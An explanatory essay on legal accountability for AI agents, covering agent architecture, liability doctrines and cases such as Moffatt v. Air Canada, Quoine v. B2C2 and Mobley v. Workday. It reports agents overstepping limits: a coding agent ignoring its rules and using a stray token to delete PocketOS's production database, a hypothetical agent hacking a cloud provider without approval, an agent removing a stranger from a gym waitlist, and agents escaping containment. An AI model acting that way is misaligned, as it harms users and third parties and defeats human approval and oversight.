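# Which component of an AI agent should bear accountability in legal proceedings

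## What an AI agent is made of and who answers for each part

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and carrying out actions, in software or in the physical world. Examples include a car that drives itself across a city and a program that checks a firm's invoices against its orders and pays the suppliers. Both are made of layers, often from different companies. When an agent injures someone or loses their money, the victim wants compensation and a regulator may want to impose a fine, but neither can collect from software. A court, regulator or investigator therefore has to trace what a layer did back to a person or company accountable for it. How hard this is depends a good deal on how the makers assembled the agent.

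### Inside an automated vehicle

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical design of a self-driving vehicle as a pipeline. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and software compares the data with a stored map to locate the vehicle. A perception module detects nearby objects, classifies them and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. The planner uses these forecasts to decide what to do and compute a path, and the controller turns the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

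Each module passes a specific output, such as a list of objects or a path, to the next. If these outputs were recorded, an investigator can compare them with what was on the road. If a cyclist was missing from the list of objects, the planner had no information that she was there. If she was listed and the path still ran through her, the investigator would suspect prediction or planning. Engineers can also replace one module without rebuilding the rest, which makes it practical for several suppliers to share responsibility for one car.

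Modular designs are weakest where the modules connect. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that engineers may tune a perception module to score well on detection tests that have little to do with planning, and that a prediction module may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. Every module can then meet its own specification while the vehicle drives badly, and the fault lies in how someone combined them. In many newer vehicles, the boundaries between modules are even less clear because one jointly trained network does most of the processing between the sensors and the steering.

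### Inside a software agent

Most software agents are built around a base model, a trained neural network (usually a large language model) that chooses the next step. On its own, the model only takes in text or images and outputs text. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) therefore defines an agent built on a language model as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, in which M is the model (or several models) and H is the software around it. In this definition, H turns raw signals into something the model can read, selects what goes into the prompt, runs the loop, converts the model's output into operations, stores records and intermediate results, and checks or blocks what the model proposes.

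Engineers call H the "harness" or the "scaffold". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that "scaffold" can also mean only what engineers assemble before the model runs, but adds that this distinction does not hold in practice because agents keep rebuilding that material as they run. Here, "scaffold" means the whole layer around the model.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request. The scaffold builds a prompt from the request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (programs or services the agent can call), the agent's permissions and details such as the current folder. It sends the prompt to the base model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool,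 the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one user request, until the model returns a final message.

The base model does not execute actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request, which either the customer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out. Ordinary software therefore runs between the request and the action, and it could block the action.

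The owner of that stretch varies by tool. The customer's application runs most tools, including database queries and file edits, but Anthropic's servers run web searches and some code without involving the customer's application. The safeguards vary too. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover outside tools that a user connects, which have to enforce their own limits. If they enforce none, there may be no check on what they do.

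The fault may also lie in the prompt, which several parties help write. In Codex, software on the user's side supplies the instructions and tool definitions, OpenAI's server controls the system message and decides the order of the opening items, and the user's settings files can add more. The prompt also changes during a long task, because Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Suppose a user told the agent at the start not to delete anything, and the shortened version left this out. If the agent then deleted a file, the base model would have worked correctly from a faulty prompt, and an investigator who read only the model's output would wrongly blame the model.

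Some agents also hand sub-tasks to other agents. In an interview for *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock, a senior advisor at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes one assignment spreading across thousands of specialised subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

### The companies and people behind the layers

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parties. It draws on a working group of more than twenty members of the country's legal community, some from AI companies. The table summarizes what the group thought each party does and does not control.

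| Party | Role | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supplies the base model | Training data and method, safety tests, built-in guardrails | How others adapt, prompt and use the model |
| Tool provider | Supplies programs or services the agent calls | The tool's code, access controls, security | When the agent calls the tool, and in what context |
| Platform provider | Offers a service on which others build agents | Terms of use, the models and applications it hosts | The form and use of the finished agent |
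| System provider | Combines model, scaffold and tools into a finished agent | System prompts, choice of tools, approval features | How far customers rely on the agent, and the data they feed it |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to use for its own purposes | Permissions, choice of task, human oversight | Flaws in the agent's design, outages of outside tools |
| User | Gives the agent its instructions | Goals, limits, approvals at set points | Flaws in the agent's design, outages of outside tools |

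These are archetypes, and one company can fill several rows. A model developer that sells its own coding agent is also a system provider, and a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both system provider and deployer. Often, though, different firms fill them. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. The agent came from Cursor, the base model from Anthropic and the storage from a cloud provider. In a vehicle, the corresponding parties are the suppliers of sensors and software modules, the developer of the automated driving system, the manufacturer, the fleet operator and any human who supervises the drive.

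The model developer has the most power over an agent's basic tendencies but usually knows the least about the job the agent will do. The deployer knows the job and its dangers but cannot retrain the model. The developer's control also depends on how the model is distributed. IMDA observes that a developer who provides a model over the internet can cut off a customer's access, but cannot do so once people have downloaded the model and run it themselves.

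### Why a component cannot be a defendant

A lawsuit needs a defendant with legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and bear duties. Humans have it, and so do companies, which can own money and lose it in a judgment, but an AI system is property. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that US federal procedure treats the capacity to be sued as a threshold question, and they compare AI with animals: a person bitten by a dog sues its owner or keeper. A planner or base model is even further from personhood because it is only part of a piece of property, as a brake is part of a car.

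Weinstock and colleagues Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain take the animal comparison further. Farrar explains that their scheme borrows from medieval English law on dogs, foxes and wolves to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. The comparison works well for a hospital's triage system, which has an obvious owner. But an openly available model that thousands of developers have copied and modified has no single keeper to answer for it.

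In law, an "agent" is a person authorised to act for someone else, the principal. An AI agent is not an agent in that sense, although lawyers borrow parts of agency law by analogy, for example when they ask whether a company supervised its software with reasonable care.

Several US states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* bars every governmental entity in the state from granting or recognising it. Idaho, North Dakota and Tennessee have similar laws. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) concedes that these bans have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no rights or duties to lose, but objects that they stop judges from changing course later. It mainly argues that penalties might influence an advanced agent's behaviour if the agent had property to lose.

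That argument concerns future systems, and the commentary says that personhood for today's language models is probably unwarranted. Personhood would also do little for a victim unless the agent had enough money to pay compensation, which a human or company would first have to provide. It would make the whole agent a defendant without identifying which of its layers had failed.

### Three questions in one

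Asking which component is accountable can mean asking which part caused the harm, who answers for that part, or which part must provide evidence. Suppose an automated delivery van hits a cyclist at dusk because its perception module, made by an outside supplier, classified her as a shadow. The module caused the collision, but the company that has to answer to the cyclist may be the van's manufacturer or the fleet operator, neither of which wrote the module. The most useful evidence may be in the log of the planner, which worked correctly but received input that contained no cyclist.

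If an agent pays a forged invoice because its base model treated a line of text in the document as an instruction, the deployer may have to cover the loss. The scaffold holds the record of prompts and tool calls, but the deployer may be unable to obtain some of the evidence about the model. In Codex, for example, the user's side receives a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block that Bolin says OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

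A proceeding can often settle one of these questions and leave another open. A statute or contract can fix who pays before anyone knows which module failed, and investigators may know exactly what happened but still struggle to find a responsible person. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, nobody supervised the copying, and the developer can say that it made a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. On their account, each human involved can cite the machine's autonomy to avoid responsibility.

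Most of IMDA's working group was less worried. They thought contract and negligence could deal with many cases, though the law might need some adapting, and that the bigger problem would be the cost and difficulty of proof. Some members thought a claimant might find it nearly impossible to show what had gone wrong inside a component that had learned its behaviour from data. The majority's view conflicts less with Mukherjee and Chang's than it seems to, because their example depends on copyright rules that require a deliberate act, specific knowledge or a power to supervise, whereas someone who sues in negligence needs to show only a lack of reasonable care.

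### The legal terms

The cyclist's case can carry the main concepts. Suppose that her losses come to $100,000.

*Negligence* means causing someone damage by breaching a duty to take reasonable care towards them. The fleet operator is negligent if it keeps the van on the road after its mechanics have reported a misaligned camera.

Under *strict product liability*, the maker pays for harm caused by a defective product, however careful the maker was. If a flaw in the braking software caused the collision, the manufacturer owes the cyclist compensation even if it tested the software thoroughly.

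A *defect* is a condition that makes a product less safe than the law requires. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list the three kinds that US law recognises. A manufacturing defect might be a cracked sensor mount on one van, a design defect might cause every van of that model to miss cyclists at dusk, and a warning defect might be a manual that doesn't mention the problem. They add that courts in design cases may compare the product with alternative designs, which makes the maker's care relevant again. They also note that software resembles both a product and a service, and that harm from a service usually leads to a negligence claim.

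*But-for causation* is the test of whether the harm would have happened even without the alleged cause. If the cyclist swerved into the van's path so late that no vehicle could have stopped, the perception module's failure was not a but-for cause of her injuries. One accident can have several but-for causes. For example, a missed detection and a disabled emergency brake may each have been necessary for the collision.

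*Foreseeability* limits liability to harm that a reasonable person would have anticipated. Generally, only the type of harm must be foreseeable, not how it came about. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial loss. The group admitted that it can be hard to distinguish the type of harm from the manner in which it occurs, and that a general-purpose agent may one day cause a type of harm that nobody could have expected.

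*Comparative fault* divides responsibility by percentage and reduces what a careless claimant recovers. If the cyclist rode without lights and the court assigns 20 per cent of the fault to her, 50 per cent to the manufacturer and 30 per cent to the supplier of the perception module, she recovers $80,000 of her $100,000 loss.

*Joint and several liability* lets her collect the whole $80,000 from any one of the liable parties. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, for example, she can collect it all from the manufacturer. Many US states have limited the rule, so she may not have this choice everywhere.

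A party that has paid more than its share can recover the excess from the others through a claim for *contribution*. The manufacturer, which paid $80,000, can seek $30,000 from the supplier.

Joint and several liability, combined with contribution, shifts the argument about components from the injured person to the liable parties. Once the manufacturer is liable for the cyclist's injury, she can leave it and the supplier to divide the liability between themselves, since they hold the logs and wrote the contracts. IMDA's group considered a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which one designated party would pay first and then seek contributions along the chain. It expected the resulting disputes to be slow because they would depend on complex technical evidence about what each layer had done.

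## Why the company using the agent usually answers first

When a victim can collect the whole loss from any liable party, the deployer is usually the obvious one to sue. The victim has dealt with the deployer and may have a receipt or a screenshot with its name on it, but often can't tell from outside who supplied the model and the scaffold. Judges have mostly accepted this choice. They treat what the agent produced as the deployer's own act, which they can do without knowing which layer went wrong.

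### A chatbot's advice and a search engine's summary

The best-known example is a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule, which barred claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied well within the 90 days. Air Canada refused, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

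Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, though news reports later attributed it to the airline. The airline's actual argument was almost as strange, because companies are ordinarily liable for their human representatives.

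Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Rivers had no technical evidence of carelessness, because Air Canada had not explained what kind of chatbot it was. He found the airline careless because two parts of its website contradicted each other and it could not say why a customer should trust one over the other. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The result would presumably have been the same if a base model had invented the policy, if the scaffold had fetched an outdated page, or if an employee had typed in the wrong answer.

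The decision carries little weight as precedent. In a mailing-list post headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the law scholar Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada never filed the contract terms it wanted to rely on. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from older cases about pre-programmed tools, which seems about right.

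A German court examined the same problem in far more detail. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, described two Munich publishing companies as running subscription scams. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), dated 28 May, ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal.

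Google's defence was that it merely displayed other people's content automatically. German law has long protected search engines on this ground. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a search engine that lists links is an "indirect interferer", liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges classed Google as a direct interferer instead, because the overviews answered the query in their own words and structure and, above all, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges also worried that if Google was not liable, the publishers would have no one to sue, because the linked websites had never made the false statements.

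Google added that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered with a rule from press law that a publisher is responsible for a front page that readers can understand by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. Rivers had similarly refused to make customers check one part of Air Canada's website against another.

The two decisions rest on different grounds, which matters for companies that don't develop their own AI. The Munich judges stressed that Google had introduced the system and that only Google could influence its algorithms. Google was the developer, system provider and deployer. A bank that builds its assistant on another company's model could truthfully say it has less control than that, but it would find it harder to dispute Rivers's simpler ground, that a company is responsible for the information on its own website.

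German courts have not fully settled whether operators are liable for AI-generated search summaries, though Vetrugno sees them converging and points to rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Frankfurt judges accepted liability in principle but, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. Grunecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a contrary Berlin decision of 1 June on trademark and unfair-competition claims. The Berlin judges thought users understood such summaries as drawn from other websites and declined to treat them as the operator's own commercial statements. An appeal in the Hamm case will take the question to the Federal Court of Justice.

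A user can also take over responsibility. Another Munich ruling, in a 2025 copyright case about a language model's outputs, held the model's operators liable because they controlled the infringing act. According to the headnote published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian legal database, control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but simple prompts are not enough.

### The defence that the AI acted alone

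California has put part of this approach into a statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

The ban was pre-emptive, and it is unclear whether anyone needed it. Baker Botts, a law firm, writes that some AI developers had attempted the defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant had ever succeeded with it. The only attempt the paper described was Air Canada's, which it took from a news report that presented Rivers's paraphrase as the airline's own words.

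The opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, feared that judges would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 addressed this. The enacted section lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and show that another person or company was at fault.

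Suppose a deployer's purchasing agent orders a hundred times too much stock and ruins a small supplier. Under AB 316, the deployer can't defend itself by saying that the agent chose the quantity. It can still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen such an order, that the supplier would have failed anyway, or that the model developer had hidden a known flaw. Much of the same evidence can support these arguments, and the plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim. AB 316 doesn't rank developers, modifiers and users. The deployer usually answers first because it dealt with the victim.

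The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken a similar position, though so far only in remarks by its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who spoke about "rogue" agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson criticised human-like language about AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability, and said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He thought existing consumer-protection and product-liability law should be applied first, before anyone wrote new statutes. The following week, news reports said the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR over incidents in which agents operated outside the environments meant to contain them.

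Ferguson also claimed that when companies had blamed a system for escaping control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions. That can't be true of every case, because the PocketOS agent that Brinsa describes broke its explicit safety rules. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database in about nine seconds. But it used only the access available to it. Someone had left the token within its reach, and the cloud platform did not require a second confirmation. The stronger argument for holding a company responsible is therefore that it gave the agent the power to do damage, whether or not the agent obeyed.

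Ferguson would also limit developers' liability for what their systems make possible. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. In his view, which does not bind courts, a provider of a tool with lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will break the law with it.

### Whose knowledge counts when nobody wrote the decision

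Moffatt had to show carelessness, which a judge can assess from a company's conduct. Other rules depend on what someone knew, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to apply such a rule to software in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded through a program. In April 2017, after an oversight by Quoine, the exchange stopped receiving outside prices and its order book nearly emptied. Its software then began closing the positions of two other customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether for them at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's program lacked market data, so it offered ether at ten bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Its programmer, a director of B2C2, had set that price for such situations. Seven trades went through at about that price. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

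Quoine replied that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken. Under Singapore law, that defence depended on whether B2C2 knew of the mistake or, in some circumstances, ought to have known. No human at B2C2 had made the trades, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to consider.

Four of the five judges looked to the programmer's knowledge. The program was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same output, so its decisions were ones the programmer had already made. They asked what he knew when he wrote it, and whether he learned anything before the trades that changed the position. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 in a thin market, not to profit from other people's errors. B2C2 kept its contractual claim. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, asked instead what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He concluded that such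 a trader would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong, and he would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades.

The majority's test works when a person has typed in the price. If a language model picks it, there may be nobody whose reasons a court can examine. The model developer's staff never thought about ether, the system provider wrote a prompt about trading in general, and the deployer set a spending limit. On a literal reading of the test, none of them knew anything, and a company could avoid knowledge by using a system that nobody can predict. Judges could partly fix this by asking what the deployer knew when it configured the agent and what it learned while the agent was running. That would catch a firm that watched its agent exploit a broken market and did nothing, but not a firm that didn't monitor its agent at all.

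Mance's question works much better, since a judge can ask how a reasonable trader would regard a price regardless of what produced it. The Munich judges took a similar approach to words, interpreting the overviews as a reasonable audience would, whatever any speaker intended. According to PPC Land, they also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression, partly because an algorithm's opinion does not express any person's conviction.

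An objective test also has drawbacks. Firms that trade by machine at all hours need to know that a completed trade will stand, and Mance's approach would let a court undo it because a hypothetical person would have been suspicious. An objective test also can't replace intent where a statute requires it. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which covers only intentional access to a computer. If an agent breaks into another company's server while pursuing a harmless goal, the deployer may not have intended that kind of access. Ohm agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators, but thought that hacking laws were poorly suited to dealing with them.

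### Borrowing from the law of human agents

The most relevant parts of agency law make a company responsible for what people do on its behalf. If a purchasing manager signs a contract within their authority, the employer has to honour it. If a delivery driver injures someone while working, the employer pays, even if it chose and trained the driver carefully. Applying these rules to AI is attractive because a company that benefits from delegating work to an AI agent couldn't escape the consequences by blaming the agent.

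Agency law and employer liability both fit software poorly. Legal agency requires both sides to agree and the agent to owe the principal duties such as loyalty, but software cannot agree to anything or owe duties. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An employer is normally liable for a driver's actions only if the driver committed a wrong, and a program has no legal duties to breach. A judge would have to invent a standard of careful behaviour for software before applying the rule.

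Treating an agent like an employee would also give companies defences against victims' claims. An employer is generally liable if an employee does the job in a forbidden way, but often not if the employee abandons the job for some purpose of their own. The PocketOS agent's deployer would probably be liable under this rule, since the agent was trying to fix a problem with its assigned task. But if an agent meant to reconcile invoices used its access to mine cryptocurrency and crashed a customer's systems, its deployer could argue that the agent had abandoned its job. Companies are also less often liable for independent contractors than for employees, so a deployer would be tempted to describe its agent as a contractor. Treating the agent as a tool mostly removes these defences, although the victim may then have to prove that the company used it carelessly. This seems the better starting point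 for today's agents, with agency law useful mainly on narrower questions, such as whether a customer could reasonably assume that a company's bot had authority to agree a price.

Agency law does apply directly when the delegate is another company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected each time. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not his prospective employer, but the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim to proceed on that basis.

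Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, a job employers used to give to their own staff. Lin reasoned that Workday would have been supplying equipment if the software had only applied criteria that the employers set. She saw no reason to distinguish between delegating the job to people and delegating it to software, and thought that such a distinction could gut the discrimination laws. On this reasoning, the agent was Workday itself, which used its software to do the delegated work.

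In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other rejected applicants over 40 could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. Even so, *Mobley* gives applicants a way to sue a vendor they never hired or paid, instead of the deployer. That option depends on wording in employment statutes, so a customer with a ruined database could not simply rely on it.

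### After the deployer pays

Suing the deployer helps the person harmed because they can win without establishing who built the agent. Moffatt got a remedy from Air Canada without learning who had built its chatbot, and the decision does not mention a supplier. If there was one, whether Air Canada could recover the $812.02 from it would have depended on their contract and on the separate rules about when a supplier is liable.

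With a larger loss, the second dispute, between the deployer and its supplier, matters much more. To get its money back, the deployer may have to prove that the model, the scaffold or a tool failed and that its supplier should bear the cost, neither of which the victim had to prove. The supplier may also have capped its liability in the contract. A small firm that rents an agent could therefore end up paying for a flaw it had no way to find or fix.

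This dispute can also affect the victim. AB 316 lets a deployer point to another company's fault, and in California each defendant generally owes only its own share of non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. If the court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to a bankrupt software supplier, the injured person may lose that share of the compensation for those losses. Some European and British statutes reduce the problem by specifying in advance who must pay. Elsewhere, the division depends largely on what each company could have done to prevent the harm.

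## Negligence: what each company could have prevented

In a negligence case, a court judges each defendant by its own conduct. When an AI agent has caused the harm, the court has to consider each layer separately. It must ask what the company behind that layer could have changed, whether a reasonable company would have changed it, and whether the change would have prevented the loss (the but-for test).

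In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of a reasonable precaution as a formula. A defendant who omits a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so B should be compared with the reduction in expected loss. Suppose a firm's agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying a database worth $500,000, and that making an employee approve every deletion would cut the chance to 0.1 per cent. The expected loss would fall by $4,500 a year, from $5,000 to $500. If the approvals cost $2,000 a year in staff time, the firm was careless not to require them. Judges and juries weigh the same factors, though they rarely have figures like these.

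### Alice's assistant

IMDA's discussion paper applies this method to an invented case. Company Y sells a personal assistant that operates a computer for its user. Y's terms forbid illegal uses, warn that the agent may sometimes do unexpected things, and make users responsible for its actions. A customer, Alice, gives the agent a link to a document, hosted by cloud provider Z, that contains her phone number and card details. With every new task, she also tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

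Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance and the agent can't open the document, so it breaks into Z's servers. Z has industry-standard security, but the break-in succeeds, prolongs the outage and makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers lose money to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent classifies the break-in as a high-impact action that needs Alice's approval, but notes that she is asleep and the class might fill up.

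Z and its customers want compensation. The group started from what each party controlled and asked what precautions followed from it.

| Party | Precautions within its control | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions, build in guardrails against illegal or harmful acts, disclose known weaknesses | It cannot anticipate every use of a general-purpose model |
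| Tool provider | Stop browser actions that lead to a break-in, for example by blacklisting harmful sites | The tool worked correctly, and a blacklist helps only against some methods |
| System provider (Y) | Test whether the agent obeys instructions and avoids illegal acts, add approval features, disclose remaining risks | No settled standard for how many safeguards are enough |
| User (Alice) | Tell the agent to ask first, watch what it does | Constant watching is a heavy burden for a member of the public |
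| Cloud provider (Z) | Ordinary security, perhaps tests that keep automated visitors out | Z may not have expected agents to use its service |

Members disagreed most about the model developer. Some thought it should deal only with general risks, such as false statements and leaked data, and leave the risks of a particular job to whoever uses the agent for it. Others replied that the developer has the most control over the model and should build strong protections into it. In Alice's case the two views lead to similar conclusions, because a developer can train a model not to break into servers without knowing anything about class bookings.

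The analysis favours Alice. The group proposed to judge her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and she had given a sensible instruction. A better instruction would probably have made no difference, since the agent's reasoning suggests that it disregarded hers. An approval feature in Y's scaffold seems more likely to have helped, because it could hold an action until Alice woke up, whatever the model produced. But the feature would have had to recognise a break-in from a series of clicks and keystrokes, because the agent worked by clicking and typing on a screen.

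A negligence claimant must first show that the defendant owed it a duty of care. In Singapore, this requires a sufficiently close relationship between them, which lawyers call proximity. Y may have been best placed to prevent the break-in and still owe no duty to Z, a company it never dealt with, because otherwise Y might owe a duty to the whole world. Some members replied that control itself creates proximity, since a company that decides how and where an agent operates ought to consider its likely victims.

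A similar incident happened in Australia a few months later. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, the security writer Bruce Schneier describes how a man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, to book gym classes. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent removed the person in first place as a test and reported that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026).

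In TNW's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney listed the user, the agent's designer, the model developer and even the operator of the vulnerable system as possible defendants. These are nearly the same parties as in Alice's case, but the facts point to different ones. Andrew had asked about jumping the queue, whereas Alice had only asked for a booking. The booking system also lacked a basic check on who could cancel a reservation, which would have cost far less than any precaution Z had failed to take.

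### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion of PocketOS's database was a bigger loss and involved all four layers: the model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6), the scaffold (Cursor), the tool (the cloud provider Railway's programming interface), and the deployer (PocketOS). Most of the public account comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

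According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the company's software, when a login credential failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using a token (a string of characters that works as a password between programs) that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for the deletion, and the volume held the production database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates this to Friday 24 April.

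On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that used PocketOS, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. He also contacted lawyers. By his account, more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

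Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this happened 30 minutes after he and Crane made contact. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token and an old interface that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. Cursor and Anthropic had apparently not commented publicly when Tom's Hardware covered the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

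*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the deletion command, the token on the user's machine and the token's access to the entire account. Crane is the only source for the agent's task, the rules it was under, the file that held the token, the token's original purpose, the effect on the rental firms and the agent's written apology, which he published.

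Railway had the easiest effective precaution available. Its dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its programming interface deleted at once. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts relied on the interface to carry out their requests. Railway nevertheless extended the delay to the interface within days, which suggests that the change took little effort. US federal courts generally refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, but the dashboard delay existed beforehand. PocketOS could therefore argue that Railway knew of the danger and had guarded against it only for people who used the dashboard.

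Responsibility for the token is harder to assign. Crane complains that every Railway token had full powers and that nothing warned him. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. They may both be partly right. Those limits restrict where a token works but not what it can do there, and Crane wanted one that could only manage domains. If his domains belonged to the same project as the production database, a token limited to that project might still have allowed the deletion.

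PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by keeping the token off a computer that an agent was using. In PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), Crane called having a production key on the machine "our mistake", but compared his suppliers to a carmaker that sells airbags and doesn't install them. PocketOS could also have kept a recent copy of the database with another provider. The agent would still have deleted the original, but recovery that weekend would have been much easier. A court that applied comparative fault would probably reduce PocketOS's compensation because of both omissions.

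Cursor's position depends on whether PocketOS had human approval switched on, which Crane doesn't say. He quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems and advised having a human approve privileged operations. If approval was on and the command ran anyway, Cursor's safeguard failed, but if someone at PocketOS had switched it off to save time, Cursor has a good defense. Approval might not have helped in any case. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the volume belonged only to the test environment, and a developer shown a long volume identifier could easily have assumed the same.

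The written rules were a weak precaution, whoever wrote them. The agent quoted one rule to Crane that prohibited destructive commands in git (a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user had asked for them. Read literally, that rule did not cover a command to a cloud provider. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to the model, and that the interfaces and tokens have to enforce the limits.

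A claim against Anthropic would be the hardest to prove. The company could presumably train its models to ask more reliably before they do anything irreversible, but it had no way to know that a PocketOS file contained a powerful token. PocketOS would have to show that a reasonable developer would have achieved a lower failure rate, and that the lower rate would have prevented the loss of this database.

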